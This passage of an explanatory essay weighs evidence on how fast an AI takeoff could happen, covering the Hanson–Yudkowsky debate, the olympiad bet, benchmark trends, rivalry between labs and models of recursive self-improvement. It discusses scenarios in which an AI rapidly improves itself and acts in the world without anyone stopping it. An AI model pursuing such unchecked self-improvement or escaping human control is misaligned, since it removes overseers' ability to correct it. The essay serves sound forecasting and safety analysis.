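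One commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that if someone had sent today's research papers back to 2008 without the chips, people would have got a long way quickly and known what hardware to build. With only the chips, they might eventually have invented today's methods. Another defender pointed out that a laptop can run a good language model once someone has trained it. The reviewer replied that models small enough for a laptop are much weaker than the best ones, and that Yudkowsky's human-level mind would presumably have been able to keep learning.

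Yudkowsky later said that researchers needed huge amounts of computing power because of their own limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. This is a convenient explanation for a failed prediction, and nobody can test it yet. But if it is true, companies' enormous data centres could make a takeoff faster, because an AI that discovered a much more efficient algorithm would already have the chips to run a vast number of copies of itself. The evidence about computing power therefore counts strongly against a takeover from somebody's basement, but much less against a fast takeoff inside a large company.

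### The reviewer's verdict

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but thought one could argue for anything from a draw to a large win for Hanson. The table lists each of the reviewer's judgements and the part of the takeoff question it concerns.

| Question | Reviewer favoured | Relevance to takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Is hand-coded knowledge a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky | Little |
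| Will AI arrive before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky, slightly | Little |
| Can AI systems easily exchange what they learn? | Hanson, though Christiano disagreed | Number of leaders |
| Do one project's improvements help the others? | Hanson | Number of leaders |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson | Speed and number of leaders |
| Does AI need knowledge that humans have accumulated? | Unclear | Speed |
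| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Unclear | Speed and number of leaders |

Yudkowsky's two clear wins were about how people would build AI and provide little evidence about takeoff. Hanson's three were all relevant to whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. The review therefore supports the idea of several competing leaders more strongly than its close overall score suggests, but it contains hardly any direct evidence about how long a takeoff would last.

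The last question in the table shows how much the scoring depends on interpretation. Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten insights, or even one or two, separated the AI of the time from human level, while Hanson expected thousands of small improvements. OpenAI's Sam Altman later described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in hundreds of small ways, which sounds like Hanson's view. But a commenter thought the main difference was more computing power, and was willing to bet that a very simple program would match GPT-4 within two or three years.

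Years after the debate, Yudkowsky also recalled making a successful prediction. He said he had pointed out to Hanson that humans design cars without having a part of the brain specially for this, which suggested that a single system could handle many fields. The reviewer searched the debate for "car" and "cortex" and found only some related claims. Yudkowsky may have made the point elsewhere, but people's memories of what they used to think are risky to rely on, as with the researchers who recalled their old estimates in the 2020 survey.

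Another reader who revisited the debate thought Yudkowsky came off better overall, despite wrongly dismissing large, simple neural networks. Christiano thought it reasonable to postpone judgement on most of the questions, because the events the debate was really about hadn't happened yet.

### AlphaGo Zero

People had already argued over the reviewer's question about human knowledge in 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from human experts' games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, reached a superhuman level in three days, and was stronger than any previous version.

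Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). He understood Hanson to have said that accumulated knowledge mattered more than an AI's design, yet AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. Hanson had also expected AI companies to depend on components from many other firms, but a single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple program. And Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years. Yudkowsky concluded that something resembling foom could happen even without self-improvement. He admitted that he wouldn't have predicted such fast progress and had lost money betting against it.

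Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for AlphaGo Zero. He saw it as one more of the many simple tools computer scientists have found that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, and that managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He wanted to know how fast one system could improve compared with the rest of the world, across a range of tasks as wide as the whole economy, and he learned very little about that from success at one game.

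Hanson's reply is partly reasonable. If he expected people to find a powerful narrow tool every few years, finding one shouldn't change his mind much. But he didn't say how many such tools would count against his view, and a view that fit any number of them would be impossible to refute. A reader in the same discussion suggested the better test of whether AI systems would keep becoming more capable over a long period without becoming more complex.

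Language models later provided some of that evidence. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was much larger, and it could do many more things. This supports Yudkowsky more than Go did, because the new abilities covered a wide range of subjects. But developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, which supports Hanson's claim that AI would need human knowledge. Christiano said he would have given Hanson this point, since the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating people.

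Developers have since combined the two approaches. They train a model on human writing, then have it practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. This practice is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned. If it comes to matter more than imitation, AI could move past human knowledge faster than it absorbed it. The evidence about human content could therefore still come to favour Yudkowsky's view.

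### The village idiot and Einstein

In 2008, Yudkowsky used a chart that placed a village idiot and Einstein very close together on a scale of intelligence, because their brains are nearly identical compared with a chimpanzee's and there might be a huge amount of room above Einstein. Many readers took this to mean that AI would go from village idiot to Einstein almost immediately.

In 2025 an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the chart was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he added that AI had covered that distance in less than 7 percent of its 75-year history, or about five years, and had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. He also said that this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had made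 a clear bet against him, and that he had won, presumably referring to his bet with Christiano about the mathematics olympiad.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, posted Yudkowsky's reply on LessWrong. Shlegeris had long thought the chart was the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about AI, and that they had never publicly dealt with the mistake. Another commenter objected that the chart was about the space above human intelligence, which recent progress had no bearing on, and Shlegeris agreed that he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he hadn't needed to retract anything. Yudkowsky said he had been admitting a mistake about how long it would take to get from one level to the other, but he stood by his claim about the space above human intelligence.

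Some commenters thought it was too early to call the chart a mistake, since five years is very short compared with the history of AI. One wrote that the best language models could barely reason up to December 2024, and that eight months later two of them had performed at gold-medal level on olympiad problems. Others quoted in reply Yudkowsky's original claim that a takeoff would last "weeks or hours". Scott Alexander had once described a hard takeoff as an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February had solved a famous mathematical problem and started building a ring around the sun. A former MIRI employee wrote that they had understood Yudkowsky to mean days, weeks or months when they worked there, and thought that many predictions from people around MIRI at the time made sense only on that reading.

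People who expected AI to go from useless to superhuman within weeks or months were wrong. AI systems have spent years somewhere in between, and people have used them throughout. The implications for takeoff are less clear, because human researchers did most of the work during those years. Suppose that crossing the human range takes five years of research at today's pace. AI that made research ten times faster would cut that to six months, and AI that made it a hundred times faster would cut it to about eighteen days. The years of gradual progress therefore make a takeoff of a few hours much harder to defend, but a takeoff of weeks would still be possible if research could speed up a hundredfold without waiting for chips and experiments.

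A further defence was that language models are a special case. They reach roughly human level quickly, the argument went, because developers can collect enormous amounts of ordinary human writing, and then improve more slowly because there is very little writing by geniuses. An AI that didn't learn by imitation might pass straight through the human range. Another commenter answered that measured progress had been fairly smooth, with no sign of a slowdown after the early gains from imitation. Even if the defence is right, the prediction now covers only a kind of AI that nobody has built, rather than AI in general.

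A commenter in the same thread pointed out that Christiano's prediction hadn't come true yet either. World output had not doubled within four years, and AI had had little visible effect on it. The commenter argued that anyone who believed takeoff had begun, or was only a year or two away, was describing what Christiano would have called a fast takeoff. Christiano's test is about the economy, so years of smooth progress in AI's abilities don't settle it.

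### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano had difficulty finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky suggested events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect anyone to spend that much before the danger arrived. He was willing to bet on growth, but the bet would have been hard to settle because Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

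Yudkowsky and Christiano did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition in which school students attempt six very difficult problems. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano initially thought this much less likely, but settled on 8 percent after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four competitions from 2022 to 2025.

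Christiano recorded the terms of the bet in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He wrote that if he lost, he would raise his estimate of a hard takeoff from perhaps 30 percent to 50 percent, because losing would suggest that progress depended on how much effort people put into a problem rather than on a slow and steady increase in the scale of machine learning. Very few people in the takeoff debate have said in advance how a result would change their estimates.

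He also listed reasons why the result would mean less than it seemed to. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, so the bet mainly tested a personal intuition. There was almost no trend to extrapolate. Companies had invested little in the field, so a sudden jump there would be weak evidence about fields where they had invested heavily.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their AI systems had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's was a general-purpose language model that had the same time limits as the students and no internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

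The win was less dramatic than the odds suggest. Epoch AI pointed out in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that both systems solved the same five problems and failed the sixth. On a difficulty scale used by the American team's coach, the five solved problems scored between 5 and 25, and the sixth scored 50. One of Google's models had already solved a problem rated 30 in an American competition that spring, so the olympiad had no problem of intermediate difficulty that could have revealed a new ability. Epoch AI thought the real achievement was reliability, because each system produced five complete proofs with only one attempt.

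The systems did not solve the sixth problem, which fits Christiano's more confident prediction that AI would fail on the hardest problems. Another Google system had reached silver-medal level in 2024, so the gold medal followed a year of visible progress. The result is therefore good evidence that AI was advancing faster than Christiano had expected, but weaker evidence that it advanced in a jump. After the competition, a person could reasonably have expected powerful AI sooner without changing their view of takeoff much.

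### How large the change should be

Christiano said that if Yudkowsky won, he should get "1 bit of epistemic credit". This means that an outside observer should double their odds on Yudkowsky's being the better forecaster, since he had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less, because the probabilities of that outcome were 92 and 84 percent. This follows from Bayes' rule, which can be written in terms of odds:

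New odds = old odds × (probability of the observation on one view / probability on the other view)

Suppose someone thinks gradual and fast takeoff are equally likely, then observes something that had an 80 percent chance of happening if takeoff will be gradual and a 40 percent chance if it will be fast. The odds shift from even to 2 to 1 in favour of gradual takeoff, so its probability rises from 50 to 67 percent. If the observation had an 80 percent chance either way, the odds would stay even, however striking it was.

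One commenter thought that doubling the odds after a single competition was far too strong, given how little time either man had spent on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much. Someone with a good general view of AI can still make a bad quick guess about mathematics competitions.

In 2025 Steven Byrnes defended a version of the older fast-takeoff scenario, in which a new kind of AI, unlike language models, becomes superintelligent very quickly. He thought that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expected language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He said they no longer asked whether the older scenario was true, and found it funny that anyone had ever believed it.

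Another safety researcher replied that there was now some evidence against the older scenario, though not enough to refute it. Gradual takeoff predicts heavy investment before the most powerful systems arrive, because weaker systems are already valuable. The fast-takeoff view makes almost no prediction about investment, and Yudkowsky had expected little economic effect beforehand. The researcher therefore thought the investment boom should shift the odds towards gradual takeoff by about 2 to 1.

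A shift of that size would change an undecided person's view much more than a confident person's. Someone who had given fast takeoff a 95 percent chance, or odds of 19 to 1, would move to 9.5 to 1, which is still about 90 percent. The researcher had other reasons for expecting a slower takeoff, mainly that computing power drives progress and that people usually build a poor version of something before a good one. He gave only about a 3 percent chance that a small team with a few dozen leading chips would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within two weeks. But he gave about a 20 percent chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress at some point before extremely powerful superintelligence, and he thought people working on AI safety tended to underrate this possibility.

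Defenders of the fast view object that the investment boom doesn't count against it. One of them wrote on LessWrong that the fast view had always been about what happens once AI is good enough to do AI research and improve itself. Smooth progress and heavy spending before that point are compatible with both views, he argued, so the odds shouldn't change. He acknowledged that progress so far had been slightly smoother than he expected, which means he should change his odds at least a little. But he would still have bet at 2 to 1 that Christiano's predictions about growth would prove false, because companies were scaling up AI much faster than it was producing economic value.

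One commenter replied to him that AI was already doing some AI research. The commenter estimated that AI automated closer to 20 percent of their work than 1 percent, and couldn't imagine a magical threshold between automating 99.99 percent and automating all of it. If automation keeps increasing gradually, we can learn something about what comes after full automation from the period before it. But the last few percent could matter much more than the first 20. Suppose a person has to approve every experiment, and this takes one day in each ten-day cycle. Automating all the other work would make research ten times faster, and removing the approval step could then speed it up by another large factor.

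The objection is correct that a fast takeoff was always compatible with heavy investment. But the investment boom can count against the fast view if that view spread its probability more widely over booms, slumps and stagnation. That is why 40 percent might be a fair figure for the fast view in the example, although nobody wrote one down in advance. People choosing the figures now already know what happened, and can easily make their own side look less surprised than it was.

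The observations in favour of gradual takeoff also overlap. Shared designs, the importance of computing power and the investment boom all follow partly from the success of large neural networks. If the three were independent and each favoured gradual takeoff by 2 to 1, together they would favour it by 8 to 1. Counting all three in full probably counts the success of large neural networks more than once.

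These figures give a rough check on how much someone's opinion should have changed. A person whose probability for fast takeoff fell from 60 percent to 5 percent would need evidence worth about 28 to 1, or nearly five independent observations as strong as the one in the example. Predictions made before language models don't provide that much evidence. They may have been persuaded by an argument such as Christiano's, which can change someone's mind without any new observation, or found the older scenario harder to take seriously after using a chatbot.

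## What measurements show about pace, rivalry and self-improvement

Much of what Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about in 2008 was impossible to measure at the time. Researchers can now estimate how fast AI systems improve and how far ahead the leading company is. Self-improvement is harder to measure because most of the evidence is inside a few companies.

### Jumps in past technologies

In 2018, when Katja Grace reviewed the arguments for a sudden jump in AI progress, AI Impacts had verified only about five technological jumps worth more than ten years of progress. Grace (2020) reported on a larger search of 37 technological trends in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Ten events had each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress on the old trend, and five others by ten to a hundred years. The first nuclear weapons were one of the large jumps and, according to the magazine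 Discover, represented about 6,000 years of earlier progress.

Fifteen jumps in 37 trends probably overstates how often technologies jump, because AI Impacts didn't pick the trends at random. It started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them from people who answered its questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). Few people would suggest a technology that had improved steadily. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* also lists 53 events that produced smaller or less robust jumps.

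So large jumps do happen, more often than Grace's 2018 review implied, but they are still the exception.

### The speed-up since 2024

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

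In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had covered before. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but METR (2026) put the doubling time of the time horizon since 2024 at only 89 days. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the measure became unreliable for the strongest models just as companies began to claim that AI was speeding up their research.

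The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't have this ceiling. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Linear growth in the index can still correspond to exponential growth in another measure. Epoch AI noted that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

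In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. It estimated that the pace changed in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. At five points per doubling, 8 points a year would double METR's time horizon every seven or eight months, and 14 points would double it about every four. METR's tasks and Epoch's index therefore show a fairly similar speedup, though companies train their models on the kinds of problem that both contain.

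Reasoning models came closest to producing a jump in this record. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, when the trend for models without reasoning had reached about 134. The gap equaled a little over a year of progress at the earlier rate, while the 2007 jump in computer chess equaled five years.

Progress sped up too early for AI doing AI research to be the cause. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, pointed out that the acceleration came at least 18 months before coding tools began to help researchers. He thought it happened because companies were rapidly expanding new training methods from a very low starting point. If so, the faster pace should be temporary, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending on those methods once it takes up much of the budget.

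Progress had neither slowed nor sped up again by September 2026. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index that month. The straight line Epoch had fitted to models released up to June predicted 165. This is a useful check because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting a sudden acceleration from automated AI research as a possible use of the method.

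The tests may also exaggerate how much changed. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined. It found none on the fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions companies hadn't been training for, though Epoch had only a year of earlier data for comparison. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

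Like the earlier evidence of smooth progress, these measurements leave open how fast AI would improve once it did nearly all the research.

### How close the rivals are

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that no later model had led for as long. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The leading model has changed 17 times since, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

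The figure of 17 counts changes in the leading model, not the leading company, so it makes the race look closer than it was. In Epoch's list of record-setting models, only nine of the changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, one OpenAI model replaced another. Google held first place twice between September 2024 and June 2026, for about two weeks and then about three. OpenAI held it the rest of the time, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead.

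But OpenAI was rarely far ahead. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 156.2 and 155.0, a difference of about one month's progress. In September, Lee put Astra two points, or about seven weeks of progress, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

By November, which model led depended on the measure. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another widely used index. In the same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law.

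The economist Brad DeLong's *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* quotes the investor as saying that the best model scored 26 percent above the model at the 90th percentile in the early years of Epoch's index, and that the premium is now 6 percent. These percentages mean little, because Epoch chose the scale arbitrarily. If it had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 and GPT-5 at 50, the premiums would be much larger for the same models.

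The companies just behind the leaders aren't far back either. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, though, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress, so the lag depends on how it is measured. Developers of open-weight models may also tune them more aggressively for tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

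Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Differences in computing capacity could widen this gap if AI takes over research. Epoch AI estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the biggest American one.

The cost of competing has grown so much that only a handful of companies can afford to stay at the front. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch estimated that Anthropic's spending grew fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

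By Bostrom's reasoning about the gaps between rivals, a seven-week lead would hardly matter in a three-year takeoff but could be decisive in a three-week one. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would miss the lead of a company that kept its best system for its own research.

### When self-improvement speeds up

The feedback loop is the most important part of the older scenario, and a simple model shows what it depends on. Let software quality be the amount of useful work AI can do on a fixed set of chips, and suppose that AI does all the research. If quality doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research in a month. But research also gets harder over time, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

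Let r be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far. With r = 2, quality doubles twice when cumulative research doubles once, so each doubling of quality requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of about 1.41. The next doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much research as the last one did. The AI now works twice as fast, so it needs 1.41 / 2, or about 0.71 times as long. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last. Even working twice as fast, the AI needs twice as long. In general:

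Time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

The ratio is exactly 1 when r = 1. The table shows how five doublings would unfold if the first took a year.

| Doubling of software quality | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
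| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| All five | about 34 months | 60 months | 31 years |

At r = 2, all the doublings after the fifth would take seven months in total in the model, but physical limits would end the process long before that. Sammy Martin's example, in which the doubling time halves at each step, would match this model only if research never got any harder.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how fast it is to begin with. By a common estimate, the algorithms used to train language models become three times as efficient each year, doubling about every seven and a half months. Suppose that full automation suddenly makes research ten times as fast. The first doubling would then take 23 days. At r = 0.5, the next two would take 46 and 92 days, so the algorithms would become eight times as efficient in just over five months. The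 fifth doubling would take a year. Progress would slow with each doubling, but people living through the first few months might well call them a fast takeoff.

### Diminishing returns and scarce chips

The philosopher David Thorstad made the best-known case for expecting the self-improvement loop to die out, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that good ideas become harder to find and that progress in one part of a system is soon held back by slower progress in the others. For example, he cited economists who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs, for example, gained rating points at a steady rate while the computing power available to them grew exponentially.

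The chip example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Transistor density doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the last, which is an r of around 5 in the model above. If chips had been designing chips, with no other bottleneck, the doublings would have come faster and faster. Diminishing returns allow an explosion as long as each doubling of quality takes less than twice as much research as the last.

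Thorstad's point about waiting for other parts of the system is harder to answer. AI researchers need chips to run the experiments that show which ideas work. By one estimate, OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of the models it released, and most of the rest went on experiments. If this need for chips means that doubling software quality makes research only 1.41 times as fast, then even at r = 2 every doubling takes the same time, and software improves at a steady exponential rate instead of exploding.

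Shortages of chips and of places to put them could slow the loop further. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, found that algorithms had improved faster for very large training runs than for small ones. If this pattern holds generally, a better algorithm, however quickly it is found, may be of little use until somebody has enough chips to exploit it. Those chips also need data centres, and local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

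But an AI might learn more from each experiment, or run smaller ones. Nobody has measured how well clever thinking can replace experiments. Economists have tried to estimate this from how companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to put these pieces together in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He assumed that what an AI can do depends on its effective computing power, which is the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. He defined takeoff as the period from when AI can do 20 percent of the intellectual tasks in the economy to when it can do all of them. His best guess, though he was very uncertain, was that doing all of them would require about 10,000 times as much effective computing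 power as doing 20 percent. In his model, AI that automates some tasks speeds up research on both chips and algorithms, so progress accelerates during takeoff.

Davidson's median estimate for this takeoff was about three years, with roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than one. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year. Growth at recent rates would close much of the gap in effective computing power without any help from AI. If training compute rises 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective computing power rises 13.5-fold a year, and closing a 10,000-fold gap takes about three and a half years. A hundredfold gap would take less than two. The length of the takeoff therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap, which Davidson knew least about.

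A three-year takeoff is too slow for Yudkowsky's original scenario and faster than many people who expect a gradual takeoff imagine. The estimate comes from a model whose main inputs were guesses, so it follows from plausible assumptions that the model can't confirm.

### What the companies report

AI companies have published several figures about how much of their research AI now does. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude was producing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, and that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since AI can produce long programs as easily as short ones.

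Anthropic's staff also compared research decisions made by AI and by human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

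OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.1 to 10 percent or from 0.01 to 1 percent. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people choose the priorities. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described Astra in similar terms. A person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

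If AI does a quarter of the work, research doesn't become a quarter faster, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial published in July 2025, experienced programmers were slower when they used AI. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers reported that it made them about four times as productive.

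In autumn 2026, METR estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast, the blogger Zvi reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic concluded that its internal use of AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its overall pace, so its new model had not crossed the relevant threshold in its safety policy. Zvi thought Anthropic couldn't claim this with any confidence a few days after METR's report. METR's estimate concerned a different model that Anthropic used internally, but he considered the two models reasonably close in ability.

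The two positions are closer than the argument suggests. An estimate of 1.9 with an upper range of 3 could mean that research speeds up to slightly less than double its former pace or to well over double. Neither figure shows whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups. If research becomes twice as fast and stays twice as fast, progress is faster but does not keep accelerating, as the older scenario requires.

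Epoch's index couldn't yet settle the question either. Better algorithms account for about 40 percent of the recent growth in effective computing power, and more computing accounts for the rest. If algorithms began improving twice as fast at every leading company, the index would rise by about 20 points a year instead of 14. After three months the difference would be 1.5 points, well within the scatter of past scores. Researchers would need most of a year of data to be fairly sure of the change, and companies often test models internally for months before releasing them.

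### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues used published figures to estimate whether AI research has reached self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as progress that would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They point out that full automation doesn't guarantee this, contrary to what Good assumed in 1965.

Their version of the loop has three links. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. For each link they ask how strongly a change in one quantity affects the next, then multiply the three strengths. If the product is above 1, the loop sustains itself.

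They estimate the strength of the link from research to algorithms by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and they assume research effort has also grown about threefold a year, which puts the strength at 1. This quantity is close to what r measures, and 1 is exactly the borderline value. For the link from algorithms to capability, they use Epoch's index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

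They had almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so they calculated that it would need to add about 15 percent for each extra point on the index to keep progress from slowing. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of algorithms would double research effort, which is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, each point has added about 9 percent to their productivity. At that rate the loop would not sustain itself, because with no new people or chips, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take about a third longer than the one before. Cunningham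 and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

The sources that Cunningham and colleagues review also allow other answers. One estimate has algorithms and training methods together improving tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold from 15 percent to about 7, so a true fourfold gain in productivity would be enough. But research effort has probably been growing much faster than threefold a year since companies started running so many coding agents. If it were growing ninefold, the threshold would rise to about 30 percent. The conclusion that the loop isn't self-sustaining is therefore a reasonable best guess with a wide margin of error in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the contribution of each extra point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

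Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) gave 8 percent. The survey predates most of the company figures above.

Even a self-improvement loop that sustained itself for a while might stall. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half of the chips, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. Training then needs slightly more than half as many chips, and further work on the same process saves almost nothing. Code that already runs at 50 percent of its theoretical best speed can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI makes rapid progress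 on whatever it is good at improving and then stalls until it learns to improve something else.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training more efficient, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI is likely to do best where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in software and much of mathematics. An AI could therefore become superhuman at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at running a company or persuading an official. The system Yudkowsky described needed broad abilities as well, since it had to invent new technology and act in the world without anyone stopping it. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, but note that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data, and its progress could then quickly become broad.

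## Whether chatbots changed which scenarios came to mind

All of these measurements concern LLMs and the companies that train them. Steven Byrnes, who defended a version of the older scenario in 2025, thinks most of his colleagues have narrowed their attention in the same way without noticing, and that the older scenario looks refuted to them only because they assume future AI will resemble LLMs. If he is right, chatbots changed expert opinion by limiting the kinds of AI experts thought about. That would be a more serious effect of salience than a member of the public finding ChatGPT harmless.

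### A learning algorithm that nobody has found

Byrnes gave some evidence about what his colleagues had in mind. On the Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish technical work, he scrolled past 20 posts before he found one that neither studied today's LLMs nor assumed that they would lead to superintelligence. He also wrote that if you ask people directly whether AI methods might change in important ways before superintelligence, they say that of course they might. But they answer every other question about the future as if the methods will stay the same. Someone who answers like this still thinks a change is possible but rarely considers it.

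Byrnes takes the possibility seriously because of the human brain. People invented farming, science and rockets with a single brain design, which evolved from something like a chimpanzee's in a fairly short time. The instructions for building it have to fit into about 25,000 genes, along with those for the rest of the body. He thinks the most important part is the cortex, which has about 100 million similar units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what that algorithm is, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what a cortex does. He concludes that at least one very powerful way of learning remains undiscovered.

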